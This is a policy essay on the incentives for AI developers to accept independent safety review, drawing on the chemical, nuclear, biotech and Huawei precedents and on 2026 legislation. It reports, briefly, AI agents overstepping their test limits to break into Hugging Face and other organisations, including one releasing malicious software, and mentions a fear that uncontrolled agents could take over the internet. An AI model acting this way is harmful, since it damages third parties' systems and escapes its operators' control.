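In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere feared hostile neighbours and new laws. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and communication with local residents.

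In its early years, the American programme had almost none of INPO's oversight mechanisms. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association did not require outside inspectors to check these reports, and it did not publicly punish companies that fell behind.

King and Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic releases to compare members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by how harmful it was. Both groups became cleaner, but members did not improve faster, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox concluded that companies could use membership as cover when nobody enforced the rules.

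Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reached a harsher conclusion in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, after adjusting for the factors that led companies to join. That estimate depends on how well the adjustment worked, but neither study found the reduction the programme had promised.

In a companion study, however, the same two researchers estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. Both results could be right, because one explosion can damage the reputation of every chemical company, while routine pollution from a particular plant seldom makes national news. Companies that joined out of fear of another Bhopal had more reason to prevent explosions than to reduce routine pollution.

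Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether chemical companies share a reputation by measuring how investors reacted to the others when one had an accident. Before the Responsible Care programme, an accident tended to lower the share prices of companies that had not been involved. This effect became smaller after the programme began.

This finding is some of the best evidence that shared reputation costs companies money. It also shows a danger of these programmes, which can protect companies from one another's accidents by making investors less suspicious, even of companies that deserve suspicion. If the accident study is right, some of the investors' extra confidence was justified, but the pollution studies suggest that some was not.

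In the mid-2000s, the association started requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The pollution studies cover earlier years, so they don't test whether certification worked. Like ISO 14001, this certification sets no limit on pollution.

### Why a similar fear had different results

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Teams that include staff from other utilities | The company itself |
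| Who learns the result | The owner; chief executives see one another's ratings | The trade association |
| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment, dearer insurance, pressure on the board | Almost none |
| Direct gain from improving | More electricity to sell | Often small |
| Regulator's role | NRC inspectors at every plant | Pollution and safety laws that vary by site and chemical |

Chemical companies also had less reason than nuclear companies to fear that another company's disaster would put them out of business, because a government could replace its reactors with coal or gas plants but could not do without chemicals. Nuclear plants were easier to compare because the industry was small and its plants did similar work. Chemical companies make thousands of different products, and an engineer from a paint factory might have little useful to say about a pesticide plant.

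INPO's inspections and link to insurance probably mattered more than its members' sincerity. Chemical executives may have feared another Bhopal as much as utility executives feared another Three Mile Island. But without inspections or penalties, a chemical company could remain a member while free riding on the others' safety efforts.

### Whether AI developers share a reputation

In 2026, AI models from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems. The most serious case took place between July 11 and 13, when OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. METR later investigated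 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three organisations since April, during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that one model released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Models from Meta and Google also entered outside systems in 2026.

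If AI developers were hostages of one another, these incidents should have hurt companies that had not caused them, for example by leading customers to stop buying AI products altogether or officials to delay every developer's releases. There was little sign of either by the end of September.

Customers did not abandon even OpenAI. The Business Times reported in mid-August that the company's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the figure near $70 billion at the end of September. The second number may be too high, but a large loss of customers would be hard to reconcile with either report. The clearest setbacks were delays at developers whose own models had caused trouble. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks.

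Political attention spread further. In late September Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. That inquiry may not show that the Hugging Face attack harmed the whole industry, because Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A Senate inquiry into the attack targeted only OpenAI. Officials did treat companies as a group in that month's White House accord, which asked six of them, including xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, to accept internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, however, and the incidents were not its only cause.

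A study like Barnett and King's would be hard to do for AI. OpenAI was not yet listed on a stock market, so it had no public daily share price. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a small loss of trust in their AI models would barely move their share prices. Several developers also had incidents within a few months, so a researcher would struggle to tell whether a company had been hurt by its own conduct or by a competitor's.

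An accident can also help rivals. People frightened by Three Mile Island rarely distinguished between one utility's reactors and another's, but a bank that no longer trusts one developer's agents can buy another's. If customers switch like this, a careful developer gains from a careless one's accident and has less reason to pay for inspections that would prevent it.

The incidents so far may have been too mild to test this. They mostly harmed other companies' computers, and many people who use AI models at work would not have noticed them. But an accident can reduce trust in a whole industry without killing anyone, as Three Mile Island did. The utilities feared that the public would reject every reactor. AI developers would have the same fear if they believed one more accident could lead governments to halt all advanced training or bar agents from important networks.

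Taylor and Wolak's comparison with banking suggests that this belief could weaken as AI spreads. The more hospitals, companies and armies depend on AI models, the harder it becomes for a government to switch the models off after an accident. Developers would then resemble banks, which survived the 2008 financial crisis as an industry despite enormous public anger. Fear that one company's accident will hurt all of them may therefore be a stronger reason to set up a review body now than it will be in ten years.

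Even developers that had this fear would need to bring the companies most likely to have an accident into the review body. INPO could reach every American operator because nobody can run a commercial reactor without a licence. A body of the leading American developers would leave its members exposed to an accident at a foreign company or at a small one that had modified a freely available model.

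## Regulation, liability, insurance and customers

American nuclear operators accept INPO's inspections partly because a regulator also watches them and an insurer reads the results. Governments, courts, insurers and customers could put similar pressure on AI developers, but this pressure works best when it falls only on companies that stay out of the review body. If members and non-members face the same threat, each company can stay out and wait for the others to remove it.

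### What a company will pay to avoid regulation

A company may accept a voluntary review because it expects something worse from the government. In Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli's 1998 model of voluntary pollution agreements, a company accepts any agreement that costs less than the expected rules would, multiplied by the chance that the government will impose them.

Suppose a developer sees a 40% chance of rules that would cost it $100 million, and joining a review body would remove that risk. The expected cost of the rules is $40 million, so the developer will accept a review that costs up to $40 million. If an election halves the chance of rules, the limit falls to $20 million. The limit is also $20 million if the chance stays at 40% but joining only halves it, because the developer would still face a 20% chance of the rules.

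Officials therefore can't get much from a voluntary agreement when the threat is weak. Even with a 40% chance of rules, the developer would refuse a $60 million programme. A voluntary programme will usually require less of companies than the law it replaces, though it could protect the public equally well if companies found much cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety.

In a 2000 paper, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled where the threat of regulation comes from. In their model, citizens who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so companies can prevent the campaign by improving just enough that it isn't worth its cost. Suppose a law would bring the public $25 million of benefits and the campaign would cost $10 million. If companies voluntarily provide $16 million of benefits, the law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign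 would cost, so nobody campaigns. The public gets $16 million instead of the $15 million it would have had after paying for the campaign, and the companies avoid stricter rules.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found that companies cut toxic releases more in American states where conservation groups had more members. This fits the model, although customers and inspectors in those states may also have been more demanding. The model assumes that citizens can tell how much companies have improved. If they can't, a lax review that looks rigorous could also prevent the campaign for a law, and the public would get little in return for going without one.

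### Why companies wait for one another

Suppose five developers face the 40% chance of rules that would cost each of them $100 million. Joining a review body costs a developer $15 million and lowers the chance by eight percentage points for all five. Joining would save a developer only $8 million on average, so it stays out, even though it would also save the other four $32 million in total. If all five joined, the chance would fall to zero and each would be $25 million better off on average.

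Officials can change this by promising to drop the rules only if all five join. Once four have joined, the fifth can save $40 million by spending $15 million. But a company that doubts the others will follow has a reason to wait, so the five might have to sign on the same day. Exempting only members from the rules would work better, because a developer outside the body would face the full threat of regulation whatever the others did.

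Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman, says in CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"* that AI developers want Congress to regulate them because a company that adopted safeguards alone could lose the race to a competitor that didn't.

If he is right, the threat of regulation is a weaker reason to join than the simple model suggests, because binding rules would also stop a developer's rivals from cutting corners. If rules would cost the developer $100 million but save it $70 million in business it would otherwise lose, their net cost is $30 million. With a 40% chance of such rules, it is worth spending only $12 million to avoid them.

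Some leading developers ask for rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June 2026 that the government require outside testing of powerful models and block unsafe releases. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments. A company may support a mild law to prevent a harsher one, so these statements don't prove that either company would welcome strict rules.

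### How likely compulsory review is

The chance of federal rules has probably risen since the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote.

But President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged it to police itself, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, so the Democrats would have to find about 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

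State legislators have often considered compulsory audits and then dropped them. An early version of California's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but the final law did not. The Assembly committee counted several other failed attempts. It quoted trade associations that opposed a related bill on the grounds that AI auditing lacked common standards and enough resources. A developer that had followed this history could reasonably have doubted that audits would become compulsory, at least until Illinois passed its law in 2026.

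### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

Biotechnology companies faced uncertain rules in the 1970s. Scientists had learned to move genes between organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in 1974 and issued safety guidelines in 1976. Universities that ignored the guidelines could lose their grants, but NIH had no such power over private companies.

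Companies submitted work to the committee anyway. Members of Congress introduced bills in 1977 to extend the rules to industry, and companies that already complied could argue that a law was unnecessary. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. A company that ignored national guidelines would also have had trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

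Approval also had commercial value. The guidelines required special permission to grow modified organisms in volumes above ten litres, and companies needed far more than that to produce a drug for sale. Eli Lilly, for example, asked to grow larger volumes of bacteria that made human insulin.

In 1980 NIH published procedures for voluntary submissions, including protection for trade secrets. A company could mark information as confidential. If someone requested it under freedom-of-information law, NIH would consult the company and give it at least 15 days' notice before releasing anything. A company could also lend NIH its documents, ask whether they would be open to the public, and take them back if it disliked the answer. The committee discussed confidential proposals in closed session, and members who leaked a trade secret could face prosecution.

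The federal bills had failed by 1978, but companies continued to submit work, so fear of Congress can't have been their only reason. The guidelines also became easier to follow, because NIH relaxed them several times as scientists came to believe that most of the experiments were safer than they had feared. AI developers can't count on their rules being relaxed in the same way, because more capable models may need more demanding review.

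### How SB 813 lost its immunity

Legislators can also reward companies for accepting review. California's SB 813 originally offered developers near-total protection from lawsuits over accidents, but it became law without that protection.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version of the bill, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certificate would have been a complete defence in court unless the defendant had committed intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered the developer and any business that used the model carelessly. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and recommended that developers include certification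 in their legal planning.

In April 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model had been careful unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have given developers much less protection than immunity.

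The bill stalled in committee that May, and McNerney rewrote it in January 2026. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) suggest that he dropped the presumption then. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed the commission in August. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly then passed the bill 67 to 6 and that no senator voted against it. Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, together with a companion law that creates a state register of AI auditors.

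The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, provides no immunity and no presumption of care. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the developer's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can cite the audit in its defence, but a court can still find the developer careless. The law doesn't require any company to hire an auditor, and a company isn't liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

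A small liability benefit therefore remained. It may add almost nothing to existing law because, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025, courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety standards. An audit could also hurt a developer in court. The law gives audit reports no privilege like the one for hospitals' safety reports, so an injured person's lawyers might obtain a critical report and use it as evidence.

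Developers will have to wait even for this benefit. The law takes effect on January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to identify standards and decide which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". These auditors may charge developers market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the audit's result.

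### Whether review should protect companies from lawsuits

Supporters of the 2025 bill, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could update safety standards more easily than a government agency could, and that legal clarity would encourage companies to follow the standards. Immunity would have been a strong reason to join. If a developer expected accident claims to cost it $30 million a year, full immunity would be worth up to that amount, three times the cost of joining in the first section's example. Evidence that slightly improved its chances in court might be worth $1 million.

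But the same immunity would weaken the developer's reasons to prevent accidents. A developer that would otherwise save $15 million a year in claims by halving its accidents would save nothing, and the public would have to rely on the certifier to keep it careful. The Senate committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to attract customers, when the worst penalty they faced was losing their official status. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

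Victims would also have borne the losses from other people's carelessness. In one of the committee's examples, a company notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving vehicles but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

Lawsuits are an imperfect deterrent even when companies have no legal immunity. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so it may spend too little on preventing the worst disasters. This is a good reason to review developers before an accident, but it doesn't justify shielding them from liability afterward. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, as the backstop for developers' other duties.

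The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, both opposed the 2025 bill despite the immunity it offered. The Chamber thought terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and both groups worried that certifiers would leave out the industry's views. Trade associations don't necessarily speak for frontier developers, so their opposition doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google would have sought a certificate.

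### The EU code, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

The European Union encourages companies to sign a voluntary code by linking it to legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, which was written by independent experts and published in July 2025.

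Companies that sign the code get clearer expectations and less paperwork. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information. Only signatories get these benefits, but they are modest because a company can sell its models in Europe without signing.

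The code's chapter on safety and security covers models that could cause the most widespread harm. It requires developers to have independent outsiders test each of these models, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. We can't tell from the signatures how much developers value the outside testing in the code, because signing also made it easier to comply with the Act.

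In Illinois, SB 315 makes review compulsory. According to the Assembly committee, it applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework. Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, state officials can read their reports, and the public gets a summary. The legislature passed the bill in May 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. By September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws.

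Congress is considering a stricter system under the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose the heaviest duties on developers that, over three years, earn more than $5 billion and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the developer and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report before the government saw it.

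The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If reviewers found an imminent risk of catastrophe, they would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The summary mentions no protection from lawsuits for developers that pass review. An earlier draft proposed a liability shield for the verification organisations rather than developers, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

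Fathom praised the bill for letting licensed reviewers compete and improve their methods. Competition could also push reviewers to be lenient, as the California committee feared. To prevent this, the bill lets the government revoke a reviewer's licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless the reviewer had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy.

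The bill originally barred states from adding their own audit requirements, which would have overridden the Illinois law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, had outlined a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but had not published the text. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

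| Measure | Outside review | Reason to take part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Easier compliance with the AI Act | In use since August 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Audit by choice | Court may consider the audit | Signed; standards due by January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly compliance audit | Legal duty | Passed in May 2026; later counted among state laws |
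| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit; continuing assessment of the largest developers | Legal duty, with daily fines | Introduced in the House, not passed |

A developer that expects compulsory audits has some reason to start early, because it can find faults and train its staff before the results go to officials. It also has a reason to wait if it might have to repeat the work under the new law. SB 813 reduces that risk by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that developers commissioned for similar requirements.

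### What insurers ask for

Insurers have much less control over AI developers than over nuclear operators, but they have started to treat AI as a separate risk. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators to approve policy exclusions for AI, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI.

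An exclusion gives a company a reason to accept review only if the insurer will remove the exclusion for companies that pass. A few insurers offer something similar. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI model before covering it and pays if the model's performance later drops too far. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

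These policies show that some businesses will accept a technical review to get insurance. But they mainly cover errors by particular AI products, such as a customer service chatbot that gives wrong answers, so they are not evidence that insurers want someone to check whether a frontier developer can control its most capable models.

Frontier developers may also face claims too large for insurers to cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to settle a copyright case for $1.5 billion, five times that amount. If a developer expects to pay its largest claims itself, it loses little when an insurer refuses to cover it. Governments could give insurers more influence by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the United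 States does with nuclear operators.

### What governments, businesses and investors ask for

Governments already require outside review of some technology they buy. American agencies generally use a cloud service only after it passes a security assessment under the FedRAMP programme, and accredited private firms do much of the checking. A developer that wants to sell directly to agencies therefore has a good reason to accept this review. But the assessors check how well the service protects government data, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

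Most leading developers could also afford to lose their government contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is at most 0.5% of OpenAI's annual revenue at the rate reported in August 2026. Government buyers may not want more caution either. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions on autonomous weapons.

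Businesses create more of the demand for audits. Large companies routinely ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which accountants assess how the supplier protects customers' data. OpenAI and Anthropic have both obtained one. Anthropic also obtained certification in January 2025 for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. CIO Dive reports that many businesses also have outside firms audit their own AI systems.

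These audits deal with risks to the customer. A bank could lose money if its AI supplier leaked the bank's records, so it asks how the supplier protects them. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most victims would not be the developer's customers. Customers therefore have much less reason to pay for a review of that risk.

The California Senate committee suggested that companies might seek certification to win the trust of customers and government buyers, even without immunity. This is plausible for data security but less so for catastrophic risk. OpenAI kept growing after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and few of its customers seem likely to leave because it lacked a safety review.

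Investors could ask harder questions before a developer first sells shares to the public, as OpenAI was preparing to do in 2026. American law makes a company liable for seriously misleading statements in the documents it files for such a sale. The banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated properly, which an outside review could help them do. Banks and investors therefore have a reason to ask for a review, but this isn't evidence that they have asked for one.

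### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, accepted unusually deep review of its products to keep its British customers. British telephone companies had started buying its equipment in the 2000s, and officials worried that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined its products and their source code.

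A parliamentary committee questioned the centre's independence in 2013 because Huawei owned it and employed its staff. The government created an oversight board the following year. A senior British cybersecurity official chaired it, and the other members came from government, telephone companies and Huawei.

The reviews produced severe findings despite Huawei's funding. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that officials could manage the risks from the company's equipment. In 2019 it reported serious faults in how Huawei developed software and no material progress on problems it had raised a year earlier. The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it had inspected matched the software running in British networks. Officials blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state.

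Huawei stayed in the market for a time despite these reports. In January 2020 the British government decided to limit it to 35% of the less sensitive parts of new networks. In July it banned telephone companies from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 2020 and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was an American restriction on Huawei's chip supply, which would have forced the company to use parts that British officials doubted they could check. Accepting review had helped Huawei stay in Britain for a decade, but it did not protect the company from a dispute between governments.

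Huawei accepted this scrutiny because Britain could realistically have bought from Ericsson and Nokia instead. A government could similarly threaten to buy from a single AI developer's rivals, but it would have much less leverage if all the leading developers refused review together.

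## Public-purpose motives of leaders and employees

A company might also accept review without the commercial pressure that Huawei faced, because its leaders or employees want to protect people outside it.

In the first section's example, joining cost a developer $10 million a year and brought it $7 million, so a developer that counted only its own gain stayed out. Suppose its participation is also worth $100 million a year to other people, including rival developers and the public. Leaders who value a dollar of benefit to others more than three cents of their own will join, because 3% of $100 million covers the $3 million shortfall. A little public spirit is therefore enough when the shortfall is small relative to the benefit to others. But companies also profit from appearing public-spirited, which makes it hard to tell how public-spirited their leaders are.

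### Three explanations for responsible conduct

*Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) distinguishes three reasons a company might do more for the public than the law requires.

One motive is long-run profit. Managers under pressure to raise this year's earnings may cut safety spending and leave the company facing lawsuits or boycotts later. Managers who look further ahead spend more on safety and eventually earn more. They would accept a review that found expensive faults, even if nobody published it, but they would leave the review body once membership stopped being profitable. Bénabou and Tirole also count under this motive companies that behave well to placate regulators, and companies that ask for rules because the rules would hurt their rivals more.

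A company may also act on behalf of employees, customers or investors who care about the result and will accept lower pay, higher prices or lower returns for it. They can only do this if they know what the company has done, so the company will prefer a review that gets publicity.

Finally, managers may spend the company's money on a cause they believe in without being asked. Such managers would accept a review even if it lost the company money and few people heard about it. They can do this on a large scale only if shareholders can't easily remove them, and the policy may end when they leave.

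Studies of many companies find either no link between responsible conduct and profit or a slightly positive one. These findings don't show which motive is most common, partly because profitable companies can better afford to be generous.

Conduct that few people see is a better clue to motives. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study of volunteer firefighters in Vermont. The more altruistic volunteers spent more time training, which the public rarely sees, but altruism made no difference to how they responded to emergency calls, which are much more visible. Similarly, announcing a review is weak evidence of a developer's convictions compared with answering reviewers' awkward questions in private, though outsiders seldom learn about those answers.

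Even sincere leaders may avoid review. In another experiment, people could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. Other participants didn't know whether taking the $6 would hurt the stranger, but could find out for free. Half of them took the $6 without finding out. Likewise, a chief executive who would hold back a model if shown proof that it was dangerous might prefer not to commission a review that could produce that proof.

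### What a company's legal form permits

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Directors can therefore defend an expensive outside review even if it lowers profits.

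The law does not require them to accept one. It sets no weights for the three interests, and courts will generally uphold a decision by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it can choose whether to have an outsider check its performance. It can also give up its benefit corporation status. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had done so by May 2024.

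Who controls the directors probably matters more. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to choose most of its board. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for a planned public share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, and can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust would take over after enough founders had left.

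The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice and must trust seven founders to do the right thing. Bénabou and Tirole think managers need this kind of security from shareholders to act on their convictions, but it would protect the founders equally well if they decided to stop admitting reviewers.

A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. The foundation held about 26% of the shares when this structure took effect in October 2025. OpenAI also agreed with state attorneys general that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. These terms are stricter than Delaware's ordinary rules, but OpenAI still decides which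 outsiders to admit.

Formal control can also fail in practice. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Leaders who are secure in their jobs may also not want review. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code.

### What employees have asked for

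On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). A later count was 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

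OpenAI supported the idea as a company. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

The letter shows that concern about the risks is common inside these companies. It is weaker evidence that employees will make their employers do anything expensive, because signing was fairly safe for people whose own executives had signed, and the request concerned future tools.

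Employees had also tried to stop companies from undercutting one another. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic's refusal to loosen its limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". At the time, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had rejected.

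Resigning is a bigger sacrifice for an employee than signing a letter. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes an exodus of safety staff from OpenAI in 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left for Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he probably gave up a lot of money. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that his resignation caught the attention of lawmakers. Resignations may therefore influence companies mainly by making regulation more likely. They also leave fewer people inside the company who would argue for accepting review.

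### Whether a reputation for safety attracts staff

If admitting reviewers helped a developer hire better researchers, this would count towards M, the value of members-only benefits. Amodei (2026) makes a similar claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice.

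Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much those practices matter. Amodei gives no figures for his claim and has an interest in people believing it. Schulman's move to Anthropic appears to fit the claim, but he left for a start-up about six months later.

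Better evidence comes from ordinary jobs. In a 2019 paper, Hedblom, Hickman and List reported that about 25% more people applied for data-entry work when the employer advertised its social responsibility. AI researchers can choose among much better-paid jobs, and nobody has run a similar experiment on them. I expect some effect on safety researchers, who care most about the subject, and a smaller one on everyone else.

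### Amodei's pledge on outside evaluators

The clearest recent evidence of conviction as a motive is a promise that Anthropic made before its rivals did. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had started to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of uncontrolled agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

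He proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside the company with continuing access much like an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He also proposed that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and left the other steps to coordination.

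Anthropic did not make its offer conditional on the same promise from OpenAI and Google, as a company that cared only about profit might have. This is some evidence that its leaders valued the review itself.

But the pledge may also have served the company's interests. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed confidential papers for a share sale. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the theory that the essay was marketing for the sale, though he chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value. Amodei had also urged the government in June to require outside testing. If he expected it to do so, Anthropic was only starting early on work it would soon have to do.

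The access Anthropic gives evaluators matters more than its announcement. By November it had begun working with evaluators, but Mowshowitz judges that developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect and providing access is expensive and annoying. The evaluators also can't make a company fix what they find. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that reviews could become "a checkbox exercise" without clear standards and a duty to fix faults.

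Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon over autonomous weapons is stronger evidence of conviction. Some employees at rival companies admired the company for it, but Anthropic's leaders had little reason to expect that admiration to make up for what the company stood to lose.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

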